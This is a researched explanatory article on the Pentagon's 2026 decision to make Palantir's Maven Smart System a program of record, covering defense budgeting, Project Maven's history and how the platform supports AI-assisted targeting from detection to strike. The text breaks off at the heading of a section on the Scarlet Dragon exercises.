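# The Pentagon's decision to make Palantir's Maven Smart System a program of record

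## What a program of record is and how the Pentagon pays for software

On 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the US deputy secretary of defense, ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System (MSS) a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, 30 September 2026. MSS is a software platform from the American data-analysis company Palantir. It combines military data on one map, and staff use it to take a target from detection to strike. Feinberg gave the order in a four-page memo to senior officials and commanders. DefenseScoop, a defense-technology news site, obtained the memo and described it in *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*. The armed forces already relied on the software, and the order concerned its status within the Department of Defense (DOD), which has also used the secondary name "Department of War" since September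 2025.

Many of the platform's users work in the 11 US combatant commands, which direct forces in a region, such as the Middle East, or for a function, such as transport. All 11 commands use MSS, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Feinberg put the program under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central office for data and AI. He also tied the order to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the department's aim of linking sensors, weapons and commanders across the services and with allies.

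### What the term means

"Program of record" is a Pentagon budgeting term. The glossary of the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the people who buy the Pentagon's equipment, gives it two meanings (DAU, 2021). The first is a program as it stands in the current Future Years Defense Program (FYDP), the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, or as approved program documents have since updated it. If those documents conflict with the plan, the plan takes priority. The second is a program that has achieved "program initiation", its formal entry into the acquisition process, which normally happens at a review called Milestone B, before full engineering development. In practice the meanings overlap, because a program must be funded across the whole five-year plan when it is initiated.

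The budget meaning matters most for MSS. DefenseScoop explained that once the change is complete, the platform will have its own line in the defense budget and a place in the FYDP. A different computer-vision program, also called Maven, already had program-of-record status. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the military, has run that program since 2023, and Palantir described it as a program of record in 2024.

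No statute appears to define "program of record". Congress has used the term as if its meaning were settled, for instance in the heading of section 135 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2012* (2011), which concerns a satellite terminal. The law does define a "major defense acquisition program", largely by cost. The *2018 US Code* (2018) set the threshold at an expected total of more than $300 million for research and development, or more than $1.8 billion for procurement, both in 1990 dollars, with an exception for programs on certain fast-track routes. A program of record may or may not meet this definition.

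Title 10 of the US Code requires the secretary of defense to send the five-year plan to Congress with the President's budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject (2025). The fiscal 2026 edition projects money and personnel for 2026 through 2030. Planners sort the money into thousands of "program elements", each with a code. In 0602709A, the code for night-vision technology, 06 stands for research and development, 02 for applied research, 709 for the particular effort and A for the Army. The plan's structure is public but its data are classified, so outsiders must judge a program mainly by its lines in the department's published annual budget request.

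### From a request to an obligation

A program's funding starts as a request inside the Pentagon. The budget cycle usually begins more than two years before the year in which the department spends the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the budget process. Policy officials first write guidance on priorities. Each service and agency then draws up a Program Objective Memorandum, which lists what it wants to fund over five years. The Pentagon's cost-assessment office reviews these memorandums and updates the Future Years Defense Program (FYDP). The services turn the first of the five years into a detailed estimate, the comptroller checks it, and the package usually goes to the White House budget office in December. The President usually sends the request to Congress in February.

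Feinberg allowed less than seven months from order to completion, which is very little time on that calendar. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) called the deadline ambitious. The fiscal 2027 request must have been nearly finished when he signed the memo. DOD sent Congress the request's line-by-line detail six weeks later, on 21 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

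A request is only a proposal, and Congress acts on it through two separate laws. The annual National Defense Authorization Act authorizes programs and sets policy but provides no money. It can also run late. *National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2026 Emphasizes Reforms, Speed, and Efficiencies* (Berger, Vera and Johnson, 2026) reports that the President signed the 2026 act on 18 December 2025, eleven weeks into the fiscal year. The money comes from the defense appropriations act, in which Congress sets amounts line by line. The explanatory statement for the 2026 appropriations act, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, defines a "program, project, and activity" for budget-control purposes as the most specific item in the act, the committee reports and the department's published lists of procurement and research lines. A separate line for MSS therefore makes the program easier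 for Congress to fund, but also easier to find and cut.

Some of the money in a request may depend on another law. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) put the 2026 request at $961.6 billion, but $113.3 billion of that was "mandatory" money, which the administration expected from a reconciliation bill that Congress had not yet passed. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. For 2027 the administration labeled a larger share as mandatory, $350 billion out of $1.45 trillion.

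After Congress appropriates money, the White House budget office releases it in portions and the department divides it among its programs. Officials can then obligate it. *Defense Budget* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, defines an obligation as a definite commitment that makes the government legally liable to pay, such as a signed contract or a placed order. Payment comes later. The department must also match each obligation to the right account. Money for operation and maintenance typically expires after one year, money for research and development after two, and money for procurement after three.

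Software fits these accounts badly. Procurement money pays for what the Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Program Acquisition Costs by Weapon System* calls investment items, which are complete and usable end products, including those that cost more than $350,000 per system. A tank fits that description, but engineers keep revising a platform such as MSS while units are using it, so development, purchase and upkeep happen at the same time. *Execution Flexibility and Bridging the Valley of Death*, a George Mason University report, argues that the budget system works well for large capital investments in single platforms and much less well for modular technologies that cut across programs. Its example is joint all-domain command and control, the effort that MSS now supports.

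### Pilots, prototypes and contract ceilings

Before program initiation, an effort has no claim to five years of funding. In the early phases, the department typically funds only the work of the current phase, according to DAU. Sponsors of a prototype draw on other sources, including innovation funds, research awards reserved for small businesses, and reprogramming, in which officials shift money that Congress provided for something else. In its 2026 request, the Department of Defense sought $979 million for the Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for military use, and $1.2 billion for the Strategic Capabilities Office. These innovation funds pay for experimentation, so someone must still add a working prototype to a five-year request. If nobody did so two years earlier, the prototype may run out of money while its users are asking for more. Pentagon buyers call this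 gap the valley of death.

The contract figure that press reports often give for the size of MSS is a ceiling on what the Pentagon can order, not a record of what it has spent or promised to spend. In May 2024 the department and Palantir signed a five-year contract for up to $480 million. In May 2025 the department raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 in anticipation of future demand, officials told DefenseScoop. This is an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, which sets the terms, period and maximum in advance but leaves open how much the government will buy. An office that wants the software places an order under the contract, and each order obligates money that the office already has. Apart from a guaranteed minimum, which can be small, the government owes the company nothing until it orders. The 2025 increase therefore allowed roughly $800 million more in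 orders but provided no money to pay for them.

Palantir could have kept taking orders up to the contract's ceiling even if MSS had never become a program of record. The new status does not raise that ceiling, but it changes where the money for those orders comes from.

### What the status sets in motion outside the budget

Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that MSS did not strictly need to be a program of record. In her view, the purpose of the designation was to get the Army, Navy and other services to start organizing training and maintenance for it. She blamed the lack of formal training and a shortage of computing capacity on MSS not being a program of record.

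The work Probasco had in mind is known as DOTMLPF-P, which stands for doctrine, organization, training, materiel, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy. The Pentagon uses the list to check what a force needs besides equipment. For a software platform, doctrine would cover how a headquarters should use it in planning and targeting, training would mean a standard course instead of whatever a unit can arrange with the company, and personnel would mean permanent posts for the people who run it. The services control most of these things and, according to Probasco, do not really start on them until they see that something is a program of record.

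A program of record also has a program manager, whom DAU defines as the designated individual with the responsibility and authority to meet the program's objectives in development, production and sustainment. The manager must report credibly on cost, schedule and performance to the official who approves the program's progress. Feinberg expected the change to bring rigorous testing and evaluation standards and clear lines of accountability, according to Bloomberg (2026). In March 2026 these were intentions, and their value depends on what the program office later tests and who receives the results.

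Probasco, who thinks highly of the software, argued that Maven became so successful "because it has very little structure", and doubted that it would have grown as it did had it become a program of record earlier. Requirements documents, scheduled reviews and fixed budget lines make a program easier to supervise, but they can also slow the quick exchange between users and engineers that made Maven popular.

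### How far the money is locked in

Reuters reported that the order "locks in long-term use" of Palantir's targeting technology, in a story carried by Aaj News as *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system, memo says* (2026). Feinberg's own promise of "stable funding and resourcing" is weaker. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that MSS was now "in as permanent a position as a program can get within the DOD". The qualifier "within the DOD" is important because the department does not control its own appropriations.

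The FYDP is a projection that officials redo every year. In early 2025 the incoming defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a review of the 2026 budget, and the Department of Defense moved nearly $30 billion into higher-priority programs, much of it from work it judged redundant or of low impact. Congress then makes its own changes. The venture-capital firm a16z warns defense start-ups that a place in a service's five-year request does not guarantee funding, because Congress must still approve it. Congress cut money in the final 2025 budget for the Army's Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle, an established program, and for several communications systems, according to Forecast International's *Congress Scales Back Ambitions in Final FY25 Defense Deal* (2025).

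Outright cancellation is rarer, but it happens even to large programs after years of spending. In 2011, the Pentagon canceled the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, which was meant to carry Marines from ship to shore at high speed. It had spent $3.3 billion on the program, according to HonestMOS, an unsigned website that compiles figures on troubled programs, though that figure is less certain than the cancellation itself.

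A program of record goes into next year's budget request unless someone takes it out, whereas a pilot drops out of the budget unless someone finds money for it again. Anyone who wants to take out a program of record must argue with a program office, the services that have trained people on the system and the commands that use it. The status therefore gives MSS and Palantir an advantage, though it is far from a guarantee of continued funding.

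Delay is a more common problem than cancellation. When Congress has not passed an appropriations act by 1 October, it usually passes a stopgap continuing resolution, which generally funds agencies at about the previous year's level. GAO found that DOD has operated under one in 45 of the last 49 fiscal years, for an average of about four months a year between 2011 and 2025. A standard clause forbids "new starts", activities that had no funding the year before, and another stops DOD from raising production rates. For this reason, the Marine Corps' Amphibious Combat Vehicle, an established program, could not place its full order for 2024 on time. Officials had to use money meant for other programs to complete the order before a contract deadline. They also told GAO that exchange-rate shifts linked to late orders had added $17.7 million to the program's costs over three years. Of 74 acquisition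 programs GAO surveyed, 36 reported effects on their schedules and 33 reported little or no effect, though the sample was not representative.

The rule matters for MSS because its deadline falls on the last day of a fiscal year. Becoming a program of record would not by itself make MSS a new start; DAU warns that people often confuse new starts with program initiation. Work on MSS that was funded in 2026 could in principle continue under a stopgap law at about the same rate. An expansion that needed a larger appropriation for 2027 would generally have to wait until Congress passed one.

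## 2017 to 2023: Project Maven, from drone video to a divided program

MSS grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in April 2017 to apply AI to drone video. Over the next six years, Google joined the project as a contractor and left, Palantir joined, and the Pentagon then divided the project between two agencies. The NGA's share became a program of record in November 2023. MSS lay mostly outside that share, so making it a program of record took a separate order from Feinberg in 2026.

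### A backlog of drone video

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The new team's first task was to automate part of the analysis of video from small and medium-altitude drones, in support of the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS). The team was to label data, obtain algorithms, find the computing power to run them, and build the results into existing programs of record in 90-day sprints. Maven therefore started as a supplier to programs of record and was not one itself. The undersecretary of defense for intelligence oversaw the team, which also reported directly to the deputy secretary every month.

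NGA officials later told GAO that the department had at first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements, according to k4i's *Maven and USAi*, a web summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed the project, and Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, an intelligence officer, ran it from day to day. They began with a team of six, none of them an expert in AI or computer science, as Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. One drone could produce many terabytes of data a day. A team of analysts working around the clock got through only a fraction of it, and nobody ever looked at most of the footage. The analysts spent much of their time counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Adding 1,000 analysts to solve the problem was neither realistic nor feasible, according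 to Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), which reported on a speech by Shanahan.

The choice of drone video was also cautious. Outside experts had advised the department to start with a narrow, data-rich problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. In the Department of Defense's 2017 news article *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Cukor said he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He added that AI "will not be selecting a target" in combat any time soon.

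Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book on the project, reports that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects. She spoke to Cukor every Friday for a year, and Robert Work told her that for him AI had always been about autonomy. Cukor's public statement was accurate only in a narrow sense, because software that finds an object and leaves the decision to a person does not select a target but can still be part of targeting.

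### The first algorithms

The team's first algorithms used computer vision to pick out and label objects in images. Cukor's initial list had 38 classes of object. To train the software, people labeled more than 150,000 images by hand, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. The team also had to build its own clusters of graphics processors, because the department had not designed its cloud systems for this kind of computing. Allen put the project's cost at about $70 million. He reported that the first algorithms reached analysts on real drone missions against ISIS in early December 2017, just over six months after the funding began.

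Allen called this success "frankly incredible" and wrote that users were full of praise. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson described the first deployment, which she placed at Baledogle, Somalia, as much rougher. The armed services were resisting the project, so the team relied on people it already knew, and one member knew a commander there. Somalia also suited the team because a failure would upset fewer people.

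The software examined each frame of the video separately, so it might detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, which made the markers on the screen flicker. It also marked far too much. The analysts found it distracting and soon stopped using it. Maven then sent someone who understood their work to sit with them and adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with an outline or with a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Eventually an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed, and some of the doubters changed their minds. Manson said the technology was still "extremely shonky" for years.

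Allen wrote within weeks of the first deployment, while Manson had years of hindsight and the recollections of people who were there. Her account of the tool's quality is more convincing, and it does not contradict his account of the timing. Maven met its deadline, but analysts could not yet depend on the tool.

The software improved after that. By the time Shanahan retired in 2020, the military was using it in all the main Middle Eastern countries where there was fighting, he told DefenseScoop (*Amid a high-stakes transition, questions linger about Project Maven’s future management*, 2022). He gave no error rates, but said the software could tell an adult from a child, track an adult carrying a weapon, and, after a bombing, trace a vehicle's movements back over 24 hours much faster than an analyst could.

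### Google's withdrawal

Cukor had wanted Google from the start. He tried its research laboratories DeepMind and Google Brain without success, then turned to Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor wanted the company to produce computer-vision algorithms for drone video and to build what she calls a "Google Earth for war", a digital map that would show what the algorithms had found. *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how a user would click on a white dot, take its coordinates and use them to target whatever was there.

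Many Google employees learned of the company's role in 2018 and protested. They objected to Google taking part in "the business of war", Manson writes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD* describes an uproar over the "weaponization" of AI. In June 2018, Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract. At the same time, it published AI principles that included a commitment not to build AI weapons, according to Artificial Weapons' *Project Maven*, a page on a website about military AI. Google let the contract run to its end, although many accounts say that it pulled out of Maven.

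Officials publicly answered such concerns by saying that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. That was a fair description of software that only labeled objects in surveillance video, but not of the map Cukor wanted from Google, which was meant to turn a detection into coordinates for a strike. Manson concluded that the critics' fears were well founded. She found that the team had also hoped from the beginning to put AI on drones, and perhaps on missiles. Google dropped its objection to weapons work in 2025.

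### Palantir and the map

Google's decision left Cukor without a company to build his map. He had known Palantir since 2009, when a junior Marine sent the company some of his papers on data analysis, and he had used its software on problems he saw in Afghanistan. He now called Aki Jain, one of Palantir's early engineers, and went to make his pitch.

Palantir was in a weak position at the Pentagon. It had made enemies by suing the Army in 2016 to win a place for its data software, and Manson writes that the company was on its way out of the department before Maven hired it. Even so, it hesitated because it wanted to analyze data, and Cukor seemed to be offering it a display for other people's analysis. He persuaded it to compete over about six months with several other companies, some of which dropped out. The pilot Palantir developed in that period became MSS.

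Cukor's closeness to Palantir caused resentment. He spent hours at the company on Friday nights, and some people accused him of favoring it. He denied this, and as far as Manson could establish, nobody upheld the accusation. But she thinks he expected Palantir to win all along, because he considered it the best.

Other Maven contractors worked on the AI itself. ECS Federal won three of the early contracts and Morse Corporation also won work, according to C4ISRNet's coverage of DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022). In that report, the department's inspector general found that officials had not adequately documented the project's work. A computer-vision model labels objects in an image, such as trucks and people. Palantir's software puts those labels on one map with other information, such as intercepted signals and reports on the readiness of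 friendly units, so that an officer can see them together and act on them.

Much of this work was data integration. Palantir and its partners had to get access to each data set, remove errors, convert it from formats other systems could not read, and build a connection that kept it up to date. Palantir's Shannon Clark told reporters that data integration is the company's "bread and butter", according to Breaking Defense's *New contract expands Maven AI’s users ‘from hundreds to thousands’ worldwide* (2024).

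*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, distinguishes "Maven", the wider program that includes the AI that recognizes targets in imagery, from MSS, a platform that draws on that AI and many other sources. They also had different users. Computer vision served intelligence analysts, but Cukor wanted to bypass the intelligence bureaucracy and give AI directly to the people running operations.

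Sources differ on when MSS began. Clark dated the prototype to 2021, when Palantir gave it to a small group of users at several combatant commands and on the Joint Staff. The Army had already tried software under that name in its 2020 Project Convergence exercise, according to a photo caption in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022). The 2021 date therefore probably refers to the prototype for the commands, not the first version.

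Maven's first large test came in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. US European Command set up a targeting cell with help from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The algorithms performed badly at first, because nobody had prepared them for snow or tanks. Staff called Microsoft and Amazon for better versions, gathered more satellite images and retrained the software overnight, using pictures of the Russian column outside Kyiv. They passed what they found to the Ukrainians as "points of information", a term they chose to stay just short of the legal definition of a target, Manson told Bateman. The Ukrainians sometimes acted on an American detection within seconds.

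### The split of 2022 and 2023

By then the Pentagon was already planning to break Maven up. In April 2022 Vice Admiral Robert Sharp, the NGA's director, announced that the President's 2023 budget request would give his agency operational control of Maven's work on geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which comes from imagery and maps. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s flagship AI effort, Project Maven, moves to NGA* (2022), he said this included the labeled data, the algorithms, the means of testing them and "the platform". C4ISRNet's *Intelligence agency takes over Project Maven, the Pentagon’s signature AI scheme* (2022) specified that the NGA would control only part of Maven, although Breaking Defense's headline suggested that the whole project was moving.

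The rest went to the CDAO, which the department had set up in February 2022. In September, spokespeople for the two agencies told DefenseScoop that the NGA would take over the GEOINT work by the start of fiscal 2023, in October. The CDAO would keep developing everything else until other organizations were ready to take it on, and that handover was due to finish by fiscal 2025. The office of the undersecretary for intelligence and security, which had run Maven until then, would oversee the work, but officials were still deciding how. Neither agency would say who was responsible for governing the AI or for spreading it across the department. They referred those questions to the undersecretary's office, which did not reply.

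Shanahan thought the stakes were high. If the transition failed, he warned, people might come to see Maven as "another fantastic individual siloed project".

Congress then delayed the transition by not passing a full fiscal 2023 budget on time. The move to the CDAO could not get funding under the continuing resolution that ran until mid-December. Demarest reported that Margaret Palmieri, the CDAO's deputy chief, said on 25 October that this was "the one thing that has prevented the whole transition". The NGA's half was also late. The NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) dates the agency's operational control to December 2022, while NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page gives January 2023. C4ISRNet's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI* (2023) also puts the official transition at the start of 2023 and attributes the delay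 to the slow budget. The delay was therefore about three months.

The dividing line was awkward for MSS because the platform displays imagery detections, which were now the NGA's responsibility, but combines them with a lot of non-GEOINT data and serves commanders as well as analysts. According to CSIS, the CDAO paid for MSS licenses and managed the functions that work with text, while the NGA produced the computer-vision models.

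### What became a program of record in 2023

The NGA spent nine months preparing its share of Project Maven to become a program of record. In May 2023 its new director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency was "at peace now" with leading a program of record, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA making ‘significant advances’ months into AI-focused Project Maven takeover* (2023). The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a senior military panel that approves what programs must be able to do, then approved a requirements document for the software. The NGA designated "NGA Maven" a program of record effective 7 November 2023, Defense Daily (2023) reported. It placed the program on the Software Acquisition Pathway, a Pentagon process for buying software and updating it often.

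The agency said the program was meant to detect objects automatically, monitor activity at sea and manage targets. Whitworth also wanted to use it to decide which places satellites should photograph first, but said that Congress "just wants us to be the best Maven for the targeting function".

In September 2024, Palantir announced a contract to give the armed services access to MSS. The company said that Project Maven had moved to the NGA in 2023 and become "a Program of Record called Maven" there. It also called MSS part of the NGA's "Maven AI infrastructure". A reader could easily conclude that MSS was already a program of record, which would have made Feinberg's 2026 order redundant.

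Palantir was right about the NGA's program, but the Pentagon's payments for MSS suggest a separate arrangement. The CDAO bought the licenses, and in May 2024 it awarded the main MSS contract. In 2025 the NGA bought access for more of its analysts through its own $28 million contract with Palantir, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in ‘Year of AI,’ Whitworth Says* (2025).

Yet MSS was not entirely separate from the NGA's program either. Feinberg's March 2026 memo directed officials to move the platform's administration and support from the NGA to the CDAO, and to take over the NGA's authority to approve its security, so the NGA must still have been doing both jobs. In remarks published by the NGA, Whitworth had also credited NGA Maven with a "very agile" graphical user interface, which sounds like MSS. When DefenseScoop asked how the 2026 change differed from the 2023 one,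 the NGA referred the question to the Pentagon, which declined to answer on security grounds.

The 2023 status most likely covered the AI that analyzes imagery, along with the data, testing and computing behind it. MSS relied on that AI and ran on systems that the NGA administered, but the CDAO bought the platform under its own contracts.

The NGA's experience is also an early indication of what program-of-record status can achieve. In February 2026, a month before Feinberg's order, the NGA and Pentagon inspectors general issued a joint evaluation of NGA Maven. The full report, the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, is classified. In a public summary, the NGA inspector general credited the agency with significant progress in using Maven and supplying it to the combatant commands. But more than two years after the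 designation, the NGA still had no formal process for prioritizing or maintaining Maven's AI capabilities. The inspector general recommended that it write one, with milestones, a maintenance plan and a procedure for handling users' requests.

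## How the Maven Smart System takes a target from detection to strike

Project Maven's computer-vision models can mark a vehicle in an image. Someone still has to work out what the vehicle is, decide whether to attack it, find a unit that can do so and send the order. MSS lets a headquarters do all of this on one screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the process at Palantir's AIPCon conference in March 2026, and the company posted the video.

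Stanley, who led Project Maven earlier in his career, told the audience that the project had started from the mistaken assumption that giving troops AI would be enough. The models could find cars and people. But the headquarters receiving the detections used whiteboards, PowerPoint, paper, chat and email, according to Pirate Wires, an online publication that profiled Palantir's military work. Faster detection therefore helped one analyst but didn't speed up anyone later in the process. Stanley's team concluded that it had to change the whole workflow, which led to MSS.

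### From data feeds to a shared map

In 2024, the MSS installation at Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. CSIS takes that figure from Manson's book, and people in the industry told CSIS it has grown significantly since. The sources can include drone video, radar images, ground radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Awesome Capital's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026), a blog's copy of a Business Insider article, reports that Stanley's demonstration also used a flight-tracking feed.

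Before MSS, analysts consulted many of these sources on separate terminals, and sometimes had to work from printouts. Cukor has estimated that they spent 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analyzing it.

Once the data sources are connected, the software still has to match records of the same object, such as a radar track and a satellite image of one truck. Palantir handles this with an "ontology", a data model that turns records from different sources into objects such as vehicles, units and airfields, each with its own properties and links. A truck in the model might have a position, the time a sensor last detected it, and links to the image and the radar track. Users then see one truck on the map instead of entries in separate systems. The match can be wrong, in which case the map may show one truck where there are two. Stanley said it took seven years to connect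 the data and the older systems.

People make most decisions about this step in advance. Administrators choose which feeds to connect and who may see them, and each user can switch layers of data on and off. MSS can also adapt the display to a user's role and security clearance (Probasco, *Building the Tech Coalition*, 2024). This helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise on the same platform as the Americans.

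### From a detection to a target

Computer-vision models then search the imagery and put a yellow box around anything that resembles an object they have learned to recognize. The backlog of unreviewed imagery includes satellite images as well as drone video. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Stanley said that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with the detections already marked (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026).

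A yellow box means only that some of the pixels look like, say, a truck. An analyst has to judge from other evidence whose truck it is and whether attacking it would be lawful, and can reject the detection. Users can also choose which algorithms to run. Probasco found that soldiers switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. In one case, changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and the soldiers worked with its developers to improve it. These checks work better against false detections than missed ones, because an analyst can easily dismiss a wrong box but may never look at the part of an image where the software marked nothing.

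In the demonstration, Stanley narrowed the possible targets to one car in a parking lot. "Left click, right click, left click," he said, and the detection moved into a targeting workflow. The workflow is displayed as a board with a card for each target, which staff move from column to column. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a third-party transcript of the talk that also lists the steps in the video, gives the column headings as "deliberate", "dynamic", "in execution" and "complete". Military planners schedule deliberate targets in advance, while dynamic targets are unexpected or appear too late to be included in the plan. The car would presumably start in one of those two columns.

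The three clicks record a person's decision to nominate the car but don't show how anyone would reach it. Probasco's account of the Army's exercises with MSS includes steps that Stanley left out, in which staff confirm what a possible target is, narrow the candidates to those that are lawful and valid, and rank them by priority.

Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure for the company's target-management software, gives more detail. A military organization can name the columns after the stages of its own procedure and set the approvals that a sensitive target requires. An imagery analyst might see only the columns for targets under investigation and awaiting approval. Staff can attach photographs and documents to a target, and the software logs every change to it. The software can also import a no-strike list, which identifies places that forces must not attack, and warn users when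 intelligence is getting old.

The brochure does not specifically cover MSS, and US commands may have set up their boards differently. Many of these safeguards are also options that an organization has to configure and maintain. A no-strike list protects a hospital only if someone has added the hospital to it, and a warning about old intelligence helps only if the dates in the system are right and the user pays attention to it.

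### Choosing a weapon and ordering the strike

The software next ranks the available weapons by criteria that users can adjust. CSIS mentions time to strike, distance and fuel. Flecto's list adds munitions and "AGM match", which probably means agreement with the attack guidance matrix, a table in which a commander specifies in advance how to engage each kind of target. In Stanley's example, the top match was "STRYKER1", an armored vehicle carrying a .50-caliber machine gun, with a time to target of 4 minutes 23 seconds. Business Insider placed the car and the Stryker in different parts of the demonstration, so the video may combine more than one notional strike.

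A person picks from the list and does not have to take the top match. But the ranking depends on accurate data about each unit's position, fuel and ammunition, and an officer in a hurry will be inclined to accept the first suggestion. Whoever sets the ranking criteria therefore also influences the choice, possibly weeks before anyone has seen the target.

Once someone has chosen the weapon, a user can order the strike from the same screen. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports what Palantir representatives told the defense publisher Janes in May 2026. In one representative's example, the software sends a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot then only has to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information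 and passed it on from a phone or tablet. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defense work in the UK, said that a human stays in the loop, but that the system can adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within legal bounds.

In the aircraft example, the pilot and the person who approves the target can both still stop the strike. If the weapon were unmanned, the approval could be the last human decision. These examples concern the Palantir software underneath MSS, and Janes also discussed European militaries. The examples are therefore good evidence of what the technology can do, but weaker evidence of how American commands use it.

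After the strike, analysts use new sensor data on the target to assess the damage. According to Flecto's list, the demonstration ended with the target more than 95 percent destroyed and no collateral damage. In a real strike, the absence of collateral damage would be the hardest result to establish, because an image from above can show a burned-out car but not who was inside it.

Stanley said that the same sequence once took hours and required eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. He said his team had cut the time significantly but gave no new figure. The 4 minutes 23 seconds on the screen was the Stryker's time to target, not the time for the whole process. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the video was an "extended Palantir commercial" and that viewers had wrongly concluded from it that AI was running the war with Iran. The official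 had a point, because the video shows the clicks but not the review that should come before them.

### The language-model layer

MSS uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to process text such as intelligence reports. A Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) connects these models, which usually come from other companies, to the data and tools in MSS.

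CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe several of these tools. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and ask questions about them. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organization's own information and software. Maven Logic is a no-code tool for building and testing functions that use a language model. Another tool is for deciding what the US may share with allies, and it includes a library of disclosure policy that staff can query. Most of this is ordinary office work, though slow disclosure decisions can keep an ally from getting intelligence in time to use it.

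The language models can also propose courses of action. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration of planned features, an analyst asked an AI assistant about conditions on a battlefield, received several courses of action and began to carry out parts of one from the same window. By May 2026, a Pentagon spokesperson was telling reporters that MSS could search large collections of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models could also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections.

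A person decides whether to use these summaries and draft plans, but they are harder to check than a yellow box, which an analyst can compare with the image in a second or two. To check a summary of 200 reports, someone has to open at least some of them, which uses up part of the time the summary saved. A draft plan can read well and still rest on a false statement about where an enemy unit is.

An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The official did not publicly explain what was timed, so these figures are best read as an insider's impression. Usage is better documented. Breaking Defense reported that the models handled about 20 billion tokens (the short pieces of text they read and write) on one day during the air war against Iran in early 2026. That count includes documents users fed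 in, and it does not show how many decisions the output affected.

MSS users have far fewer models to choose from than the catalog in the commercial version of AIP offers, because MSS runs on classified networks, which the department keeps separate from the public internet. Engineers have to install each model on approved servers inside the network instead of using its maker's usual cloud service. They also have to connect it to protected systems, which "take a lot of work to integrate on", said Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic was for some time the only leading AI company to have done this, so MSS depended on its model Claude until the department switched to other models in 2026.

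Computing power is another limit. Michael's deputy, James Mazol, said at a conference that the department cannot use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). It needs its own secure data centers, which are expensive.

Open models avoid part of the problem. Anyone can copy their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, onto a closed network. In June 2026 Palantir introduced a product for government agencies that runs NVIDIA's open Nemotron models on networks with no outside connection (Mitchell, 2026, *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*). Agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights, but they still have to find secure computers to do it on.

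### What the Scarlet Dragon exercises measured

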